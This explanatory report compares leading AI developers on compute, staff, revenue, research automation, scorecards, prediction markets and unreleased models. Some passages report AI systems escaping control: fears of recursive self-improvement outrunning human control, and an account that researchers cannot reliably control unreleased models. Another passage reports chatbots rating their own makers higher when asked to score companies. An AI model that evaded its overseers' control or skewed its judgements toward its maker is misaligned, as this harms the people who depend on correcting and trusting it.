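Of the five leading American developers, only OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its compute draws over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into a number of chips in two steps.

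Epoch first has to decide whether the 1.9 GW covers only the computers or the whole data centre, including cooling, in which case the computers would draw less. It gives a 90% probability to the computers alone, partly because the other reading would leave OpenAI with surprisingly little compute, just over a million H100e.

Epoch then estimates which chips drew the power. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, so Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. On that assumption, by the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every chip of the next generation, Blackwell. The older chip draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and counts as 1 H100e. A Blackwell chip draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. That mix supplies 4.01 H100e for about 4,240 watts, or roughly 945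 H100e per megawatt. For 1,900 megawatts, that comes to 1.8 million H100e. Epoch's full model, which also includes even older chips and the uncertainty in every step, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Epoch checks the estimate from power against OpenAI's cloud spending, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, it was running at about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch divides its own estimate of that rate by the likely rental price of a chip and gets 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the estimate from power. The implied price is about $1.70 per H100e-hour, which is plausible for the time. For the end of 2024, the spending method gave a figure about a third higher than the power method. Epoch relies on the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power figure directly.

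Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's computing power relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Because OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small, Epoch allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It also assumes that about half of Anthropic's capacity consisted of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less compute per megawatt than the rest of its chips. Epoch's estimate is 1.19 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

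An estimate based on Anthropic's spending is lower, at about 730,000 H100e, but looks too low. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, and 730,000 H100e is about 42% of OpenAI's compute. Epoch estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, and that a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably used held another 200,000. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips. Its spending may understate its compute because it paid less per chip than OpenAI or added much of its capacity late in the year.

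### Which places in the order are firm?

In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | A guessed share of Google's chips |
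| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | A guessed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | Company statements and satellite images |

Epoch's methodology page gives SpaceXAI 635,000, which doesn't change the order.

OpenAI's rank above Anthropic is fairly certain even though their intervals overlap, because OpenAI spent more than twice as much on cloud compute in 2025 and had raised about 50% more money. SpaceXAI's fifth place is also fairly certain, because its estimate is the most precise and only the very bottom of Meta's interval reaches it.

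First place is much less certain. If the errors in the estimates were independent and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, DeepMind would have about a two in five chance of having had more compute than OpenAI, and Meta about a one in three chance of having had more than Anthropic. FutureSearch ranks Google first and Anthropic last for compute, while Epoch puts different companies in both places.

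The errors are partly correlated, however. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that if analysts overestimate the total number of Nvidia chips, they also overestimate every Nvidia customer's holdings. Two companies' intervals can therefore overlap even when there is little doubt about which company has more chips.

The table does not include Chinese developers, for which Epoch has not yet published comparable estimates. Epoch believes these five American companies had the most compute in 2025 and 2026.

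The companies' ranking by computing power only loosely predicted how their next models would rank. Nine months later, Anthropic, which was third in computing power, ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Meta scored below SpaceXAI, which had less computing power.

How developers divide their compute may explain part of this, because chips that answer customers' questions don't directly improve the next model. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, so it had about 900,000 H100e for research and development at the end of the year. Anthropic uses only about a quarter of its capacity for paying customers, according to a Financial Times report cited in Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026). If that was already true at the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 890,000 H100e for research and training, nearly the same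 as OpenAI. The split may well have been different then, but Epoch also believes that most of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending went to research and training. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind may have been about level on the compute that matters most for future models.

### Compute in 2026

Anthropic narrowed its spending gap with OpenAI during 2026. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Josh You (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending was growing faster, quadrupling each year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarterly rate equals almost $40 billion a year, or about 80% of what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. This somewhat overstates Anthropic's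 relative spending, because it compares one late quarter with OpenAI's average for the whole year.

Spending also became a less reliable guide to computing power. Epoch expected OpenAI's compute to more than triple on triple the spending, because newer chips deliver more for the money. But chips were scarce, and some developers paid high prices for them. Google agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. In August 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis found prices of about $1.30 to $1.60 for long contracts.

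Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX. It pays $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium. If so, its computing power has grown more slowly than its spending.

These deals can also change the order quickly. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its two Colossus data centres by mid-2026, but only about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI, and the Google deal was due to reduce that further. Epoch estimated that the five leading American developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a developer with enough money could still buy or rent much more.

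### Staff

Analysts can count a developer's employees, follow its job advertisements, measure how many recruits stay, and track how staff move between companies. Headcount is the most widely available of these measures. Epoch AI keeps staff numbers in its database of AI companies, along with a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The essay *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that headcount was growing 2.4-fold a year at Anthropic, twofold at OpenAI and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. The underlying counts are uncertain because, since the end of 2023, press reports have put OpenAI's headcount at about half the figure from market research firms, which do not publish their methods. Counts based on press reports show threefold annual growth at Anthropic and 1.7-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI in both sets of data, so that finding is more reliable than any single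 headcount.

A headcount doesn't show how many people work on new models, because it includes sales staff as well as scientists. Even the word "researcher" can be broad. OpenAI applies it to everyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure. Spending on staff might be a better measure, but Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Job postings show what kinds of people a developer wants, but not whether it hired them.

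Retention and moves between rivals would be better evidence of a team's quality. Researchers who change employer take knowledge with them, and they usually know more than outsiders about which laboratory is doing well. But outsiders mostly have to infer these moves from self-written career profiles, and one research leader's departure can matter more than many ordinary moves.

Meta's recent history suggests that expensive hiring does not guarantee a lead. In 2025 Meta recruited heavily from its competitors and spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of Scale AI, a data company. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised its AI laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher". In September 2026 Meta's best model was still about six months behind the leader on Epoch's index. The hiring had not moved Meta up the ranking by then, though its new team may have needed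 more time.

For these reasons, "talent" in most rankings is the analyst's judgement. FutureSearch's forecaster, for example, counted skilled staff in Anthropic's favour. Such judgements are reasonable, but they often draw on how good a developer's models are, so a ranking that scores models and talent separately may count the same evidence twice.

### Money

Some analysts value revenue as a measure because customers pay for what they think is useful. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game, and adds that revenue pays for more compute. Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue by the summer of 2026. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's had reportedly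 reached $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. These figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI counted only its 20% share. OpenAI has estimated that its own method would have cut Anthropic's reported revenue in early 2026 by about a quarter. A cut of that size would reduce Anthropic's $65 billion to about $49 billion, still ahead of OpenAI but by much less.

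Revenue is weak evidence of a technical lead, because gaps in revenue are much larger than gaps in capability. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's reported revenue was about 60% higher than OpenAI's, while their best models were less than a point apart on Epoch AI's index. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch, yet the best Chinese model was about four months behind. Revenue also depends on prices, sales teams and which countries a company can sell to. Google and Meta are even harder to compare, because much of their AI revenue comes through advertising.

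Capital spending can be even more misleading. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on data centres and other investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Dagens PS reports that Amazon expected to invest the most in 2026, but Epoch judges that its own AI laboratory is much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Amazon builds many of its data centres for customers, including Anthropic, one of the largest.

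Losses can also be misleading. Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $94.3 billion of that loss was a non-cash accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only about 3% of revenue.

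Commitments to buy compute are closer to what analysts want to measure, because they cover chips a developer will have in the future, but the published totals vary widely. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. In October, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported a higher total and a plan for Anthropic to set up its own data centres. Anthropic's filing of 10 November disclosed $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with payments running as late as 2045. Only $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, but that figure is a better guide to the next few models.

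Anthropic expected to raise about $84.6 billion from its stock market listing and a related sale of shares to business partners, enough to cover that year's payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had already concluded in August, from Anthropic's case, that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. But according to Dagens PS, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that the company could overstretch itself by buying too much compute. If customer demand stopped growing, the developer with the largest compute commitments could be the first in trouble.

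### AI that does AI research

Some analysts give the most weight to how far a developer has automated its own research. Automation could yield more progress from the same researchers and chips. Better models could then speed up work on their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) describes the fear that this could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly advance beyond people's ability to control them.

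A developer that pulled ahead in this way might be impossible to catch. Suppose two developers both improve by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the usual rate. If one doubled its speed, its lead would grow by 14 points every year, which is a year of progress for the other.

The most detailed public data come from OpenAI. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices customers pay. These agents are AI systems that write and run code by themselves. For every day of human work in the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days.

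Use then grew very quickly. The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reported that the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Emberson (2026) found the same trend in the data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

Researchers could spend much more on agents without making much more progress, so OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that better models may not explain the whole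 rise, because researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

OpenAI also asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. However, only 101 people took part, the choice was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

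Research judgement, the ability to pick ideas worth testing, is harder to measure and probably matters more. OpenAI's staff said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to an article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Staff who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, said they had developed some solutions with agents, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Staff still thought they were better than the agents at choosing research directions, though one doubted that this would last long. METR similarly found that models could not design useful new evaluations.

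In July, METR (2026) found many credible claims that AI had begun to speed up AI research, but found it hard to tell by how much. Standard tests don't settle the question, because only a few good benchmarks test agents on improving AI training methods, and most of those lack a comparison with people. Their problems can also be much simpler than a leading laboratory's work, so an agent could do well on them and still contribute little to a system that experts have already refined.

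The effect on models has so far been much smaller than the growth in agent use. The iXBT article reports that leading models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch's long-run figure of 14. If OpenAI kept that pace and a rival stayed at 14, OpenAI would gain only about two months on it each year. A larger effect may still appear, because most of the period since August 2025 came before the surge in agent use.

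Agents may also speed up research less than the usage figures suggest, because as they take over the easy parts, the parts they can't do take up more of people's time and limit the overall pace. OpenAI makes this point itself and adds that a compute shortage may increasingly hold research back. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but its compute had also grown, so the record isn't a measure of how much the agents contributed.

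Analysts can't yet rank developers on automation because there is no common standard for measuring it. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track and publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

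## How are several criteria combined into one ranking?

After comparing companies on models, compute, staff and research automation, an analyst still has to choose a common scale for the results and a weight for each. Either choice can change which company ranks first. Prediction markets avoid both choices by using a single test set in advance, so how informative their odds are depends on that test.

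### FutureSearch's average of ranks

In its early-2026 forecast, FutureSearch averaged each developer's ranks on five criteria, so a lower average is better. The forecast includes the working, so readers can test it.

| Developer | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
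| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

The forecaster ranked Google first for data, because of Search, YouTube and Gmail, and first for chips, because it had its own. Anthropic came last on both because it had little data of its own and relied on other companies' chips. It came first for talent because the forecaster thought it attracted the best people and lost the fewest, and first for automation because its coding agent, Claude Code, was already making its staff more productive. OpenAI lost ground because staff had left. The forecaster doubted that Google's researchers were as driven as those at rival companies, and found it odd that Google seemed to make little use of coding agents.

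Google had the best average, but the forecaster picked Anthropic, explaining that talent and automation deserved more weight. The forecaster didn't specify how much more, but simple algebra gives the minimum. If models, data and compute each count once and talent and automation each count w times, Anthropic's total is 11 + 2w and Google's is 4 + 6w. The lower total is better, so Anthropic ranks first when w is greater than 1.75. Talent and automation would then together carry more than half of the total weight.

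The forecaster also gave Google and OpenAI "perhaps a tied second place". OpenAI's total is 10 + 4w, which equals Google's when w is 3. The published ranking therefore fits a weight of about three, which puts two-thirds of the total weight on talent and automation.

That is a lot of weight for two identical columns. Perhaps the best researchers automate fastest, but the forecaster may also have recorded one overall impression twice. Merging the two columns into one with ordinary weight gives Google an average of 1.75, far ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI at 3.0 each.

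The weighting is heavy because the forecaster expects whichever company gets the strongest cycle of recursive self-improvement going to win the race, so readers who doubt this have little reason to accept the weights. FutureSearch's staff had held this view for some time, having co-written the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research drives rapid progress.

Other changes that look just as reasonable also affect the result:

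| Change to the ranking | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Talent and automation count three times | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Talent and automation merged | 3.0 | 1.75 | 3.0 |
| Data left out | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Epoch AI's order for compute | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Meta and xAI left out | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Anthropic led on models with the least data of the five companies, which the forecaster took as strong evidence that data matters less than people think. Taking that reasoning further and dropping the data column puts Anthropic first, with the other weights unchanged.

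Epoch ranks developers by the chips they used, and its order for December 2025 was OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. FutureSearch gave most credit for chips a company owned or planned to buy. If Epoch's order is used, the three leaders tie in the combined ranking, and any extra weight on talent and automation puts Anthropic ahead.

In the last row, removing Meta and xAI changes the winner, even though they have the two worst averages. Both ranked between Google and Anthropic on data and on compute, so including them put Anthropic four places behind Google on each instead of two. The Borda count, an election method that adds up each voter's placings, has the same flaw, because a candidate with no chance of winning can change which of the others wins.

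Averaging ranks also discards the size of the gaps between companies. The forecaster called Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "effectively tied" on models, but the table puts OpenAI two places behind Anthropic. It also puts Meta, whose latest model the forecaster called a bust, two places behind OpenAI. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had only about 10% more compute than Google and that Meta had about 60% more than xAI, but each gap counts as one place.

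Ranks let an analyst combine measured quantities with personal judgements, but they treat a narrow lead and a huge one alike. Scoring each developer as a fraction of the leader's total would show the size of the gaps. For compute, Google would score 0.91, Anthropic 0.68, Meta 0.57 and xAI 0.35. Talent is harder to score this way because nobody has a comparable unit for it.

By late 2026 the forecast looked likely, but not certain, to come true. Nobody can settle it exactly because the forecaster named no test of overall quality. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index and was level with OpenAI's best model on Epoch's. But Google held the top three places on Arena's general text leaderboard in the last full week of November, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

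The compute column held up least well over time. The forecaster ranked xAI second largely because of its Colossus data centres, but by the autumn Anthropic was renting part of them.

### PitchBook's business scorecard

Where FutureSearch used ranks, Rolfes gave each company a score from 1 to 10 on five criteria and published the weights:

| Company | Capital efficiency (20%) | Revenue quality (25%) | Computing independence (15%) | Governance (20%) | Durable advantage (20%) |
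|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Most of this order doesn't depend on the weights. Databricks scores at least as high as Anthropic in every column, and Anthropic at least as high as OpenAI, so no set of weights can reverse their order. xAI's lead over OpenAI does depend on the weights, because it comes mainly from computing independence. Without that column, OpenAI would lead by about 4.8 to 4.7. FutureSearch's result was fragile because Anthropic and Google each beat the other on important criteria.

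PitchBook's scorecard includes capital efficiency, which starts from a company's yearly revenue divided by all the money it has raised. When OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, this ratio fell from 0.31 to 0.11 and the company's overall score dropped by 0.4 points. Investors have good reason to mark a company down for needing so much money, but in a ranking of who will build AGI, the $110 billion should count in OpenAI's favour because it pays for compute.

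For the same purpose, Rolfes wanted to include the most significant developers of frontier models that private investors could buy into. Databricks qualified because it was a large private company that built some AI models alongside its main business. Unlike most AI companies, it also had positive cash flow.

Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, qualified because of its high valuation, even though it had no revenue. By October 2026 it had released no models, papers or products, according to a later FutureSearch assessment of new laboratories. Its score of 2.3 reflects how little there was to judge and gives almost no information about its research.

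The scorecard has held up reasonably well as a judgement about business. In February OpenAI's revenue was running at $20 billion a year and Anthropic's at $14 billion, but Rolfes counted each dollar of Anthropic's revenue as worth about $2.20 of OpenAI's, because more of it came from companies on long contracts. By the summer Anthropic had passed OpenAI.

### The AI Daily Brief's scorecard and its rival weightings

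The AI Daily Brief podcast's *AI Power Rankings* (April 2026) scored eight companies out of 100 on how well placed they were to "own the next phase" of AI. Compute was worth 20 points, and business customers and control of platforms were worth 15 each. Consumer reach, use of models, momentum and brand were worth 10 each. The last 10 points were split between a company's unique assets and an "X-factor", such as an aggressive founder.

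Google and OpenAI tied on 74, followed by Anthropic on 70, Amazon on 64, Microsoft on 62, xAI on 61, Meta on 60 and Apple on 58. Apple's inclusion shows how far the ranking is from measuring progress toward AGI. Model strength counts for at most a tenth of the total, the same as a strong brand, and only insofar as a company turns it into products. The scorecard also gives xAI eight points for its X-factor, a category with a maximum of five. Capping that score at five would drop xAI from sixth place to joint last.

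The podcast then asked four AI models to score the companies themselves and to propose better weights. Claude and ChatGPT each placed their own maker second, higher than any other model did. Gemini proposed the boldest revision, moving weight from consumers and models to compute and business customers, which put Microsoft ahead of Google, Gemini's own maker.

These results mix two things, because each AI model used its own scores as well as its own weights. Applying the four sets of weights to the podcast's original scores isolates the effect of the weights:

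| Weights proposed by | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The podcast | 74 | 74 | 70 |
| Claude | 72 | 75 | 72 |
| ChatGPT | 70 | 78 | 73 |
| Grok | 73 | 74 | 71 |
| Gemini | 73 | 71 | 71 |

OpenAI ranks first under three of the four alternatives and Google under the fourth. Microsoft ranked first with Gemini's weights and scores but comes no higher than fifth here, so its first place depended at least as much on Gemini's generous scores as on the new weights. A reader who sees only a final total can't separate these two effects.

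### Betting on the leader

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 66 cents implies a probability of about 66%. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, runs a market on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026. On 14 August traders gave Anthropic's Claude a 66.2% chance, ChatGPT 14.5% and Grok 9.4%, according to Lance's *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). By then they had traded more than $8.7 million.

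These contracts define "best" narrowly. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* uses only Arena's leaderboard of human votes and ignores revisions made after the contract expires. Under the rules reproduced in Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, the company with the top-ranked model on 31 December wins. Those rules also require traders to switch off Arena's "style control", a statistical correction for things like answer length and formatting. A model that wins votes with long, neatly formatted answers therefore keeps that advantage.

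Arena can give several models the same rank when their error margins overlap. Kalshi breaks these ties first by score, then by number of votes, then by which model came out earlier.

Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, uses the same board. It checks the text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 December, also with style control off, according to Polymarket Explorer's *will zai have the best ai model at the end of december*. Ties go to the higher unrounded score. If those scores are also equal, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*

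The August odds soon went out of date. In the first week of September Claude Fable 5 still led the board with 1,507 points, two more than another Claude model (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). By the second week of October Google's Gemini 4 Argon led by 18 points (IT之家, *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). In late November Google had the top three models, led by Gemini 4 Carbon on 1,527. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth, Anthropic's best model was fifth on 1,507, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. Google was therefore the likely winner of both markets going into December. However, the weekly tables probably include the style correction, so the order used for settlement could differ.

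Fable 5.2, first on the Artificial Analysis index that month, was eighth on this board, so a trader could be right that Anthropic has the best model by most tests and still lose the bet. Carbon's 25-point lead over Fable 5.2 is small in practice. By Arena's formula, voters would prefer Carbon's answer about 54 times in 100. Fable 5.2 came first on Arena's separate board for web development.

The markets' track record is short and mixed. On 19 August 2025, Kalshi's traders gave Google's Gemini a 59% chance of leading at the end of that year, according to blocmates' *59% of Kalshi Traders Bet Gemini Will Outshine ChatGPT and Grok* (2025). Late that December, Gemini 3 Pro was first on the board and ChatGPT eighth, as SlashGear's *Is OpenAI Falling Behind In The Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Race'?* noted. This one result is very weak evidence of accuracy, since a forecaster with no skill would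 often do as well.

The 2026 market has been less steady. In December 2025 Polymarket's traders gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March and 65% at the end of June, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. Early in 2026 Gemini was the favourite for the year's end, at 48%, according to Octagon AI. By mid-August the prices of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok left only about 10% for Google and everyone else combined. Google took the lead within two months. In both December and August traders favoured the company then ahead on Arena, so their prices probably reflect the current leader more than insight into future models.

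Some traders do look for such insight. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* describes a student who searched the code of Google's apps for signs of an unreleased Gemini model, and a day trader who noticed that people were misreading a ranking site in favour of OpenAI's GPT-5. The trader bought Gemini contracts at about 40 cents and sold them at 87. His correct reading of the leaderboard was useful to the market but added nothing to what the leaderboard already showed about the companies.

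A different test can produce different odds for the same companies. Kalshi also has a market on coding, which it settles by the average coding score on LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't memorise the answers. In late August Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, and OpenAI's best model had 83.94. Traders put Anthropic's chance of finishing first near 60%, but a panel of eight forecasters gave OpenAI 36.7% and Anthropic 35.0%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Seven of the eight thought a new OpenAI model specialised for coding was most likely to change the order. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract would win, in which case every contract would pay nothing.

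### Forecasts of who will reach AGI first

Forecasting platforms ask about AGI directly. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened in August 2025 to volunteers, who submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. An early set of 61 forecasters gave Google's parent Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. The 2026 figures shown beside Metaculus' *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025*, from 78 forecasters, were 33.1% for Alphabet, 26.4% for Anthropic and 21.6% for OpenAI. Anthropic gained about eight points, while Alphabet and OpenAI each changed by less than two.

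Alphabet may rank first partly because the question covers such a long period, even though its models spent much of 2026 behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The question stays open until the end of 2075, and forecasters on another Metaculus question put the first general AI system at around November 2030, with a range from 2028 to 2036. Over a period that long, Google's own chips and steady profits could matter more than which company currently has the best model. The forecasters may also disagree about when AGI will arrive, and those who expect it soon probably favour different companies from those who expect it late.

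Outsiders have a small chance in these forecasts. Metaculus users gave an 87% probability that a for-profit company will develop the first AGI and 11% that a government project will. In October 2026, FutureSearch was pessimistic about new laboratories. Its median date for Reflection AI, an American start-up, to reach the frontier was October 2031. The best model from Thinking Machines Lab scored 26 on an Artificial Analysis index, while the top five scored 54 to 58. On those estimates, most newcomers would reach the frontier after Metaculus users expect AGI.

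The wording of the question matters here too. On Manifold, where people bet play money, two markets favoured Google DeepMind to develop AGI first, according to The Information. A third market, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, had OpenAI and its partner Microsoft ahead on 29%, with Google on 24% and Anthropic on 12%. To win that market, a company must show its AGI to the public, for example through a demonstration or a paper, so one that reached AGI first but kept it for internal use could lose. The third market's date is unclear, so some of the difference may reflect when people traded.

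Markets on announcements have a similar weakness. Around the end of 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI during the following year, according to The Information. Whether Brockman's remark in September 2026 counts as an announcement depends on the contract's wording.

Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of forecasts about who will reach AGI first, because none has come due. If nobody has revealed AGI by 2030, the Manifold market will pay out on whichever company has made the most progress, and someone will have to decide how to measure that progress.

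## How much do developers keep from outside analysts?

Public leaderboards cover models that developers have released, but developers also train, test and use models that outsiders never see. They publish only part of what they know about their compute, data and own use of AI, so analysts usually have to guess at the rest.

### Models that developers hold back

Developers normally wait between finishing a model and releasing it, using the time for safety tests and further training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, according to its GPT-4 safety report. Any ranking of released models made in those seven months left it out. Some models are never released. When METR studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, the data included a 2022 model that the company had never released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed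 up its own development?*.

METR also studied three much newer unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. METR was able to publish a chart of their scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the internal versions had the same dates as public models and scored within 1.6 to 1.7 points of them. That difference is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year. This suggests that the gap between internal and public models was small for at least part of 2026.

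Accounts from inside the companies suggest a wider gap by late November. Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Business Today's summary of the report, *'Stop training new models'*, the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, and researchers have not found reliable ways to control them in internal tests. The best evidence of greater capability comes from mathematics. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, an unreleased Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of problems.

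Both accounts may be right, because METR's data stopped in October and an index that averages many skills can hide a jump in one of them.

Holding models back makes a developer look weaker than it is. Suppose two developers build equally good models at the same time, but one releases them at once while the other spends six more months on safety work. Scores on Epoch's index usually rise 14 points a year, so the slower developer's best public model would always be about 7 points behind. A much shorter delay is enough to change who ranks first, because developers have only ever taken the record from one another by narrow margins. At Anthropic's recent rate of improvement, a five-week delay would hide even the widest of those margins.

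A developer can also benefit from a model it does not release. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures came from informal polls and interviews. METR estimated Anthropic's overall speed-up at only about twofold, so the staff's figures are a poor guide to the company's pace. But if internal models speed up research at all, a developer can extend its real lead while falling in the public rankings.

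In August 2026, SpaceX's Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index and came just behind Anthropic's Fable 5. But Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported that the leading laboratories had stronger unreleased models, some of which they thought too sensitive to release. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leaders, although its new models were competitive at a much lower price.

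Analysts cannot simply add points for models they have not seen. A company may hold a model back because it is dangerous, too expensive to run, or not ready. Holding a model back also doesn't prove that the company is cautious. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### When the top-ranked model was unavailable

In June 2026 analysts had the opposite problem, because they had a score for a model that nobody could buy. Anthropic had restricted access to its first Mythos models, a class above Opus. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis described as the first Mythos-class model open to the public and immediately ranked first on its index.

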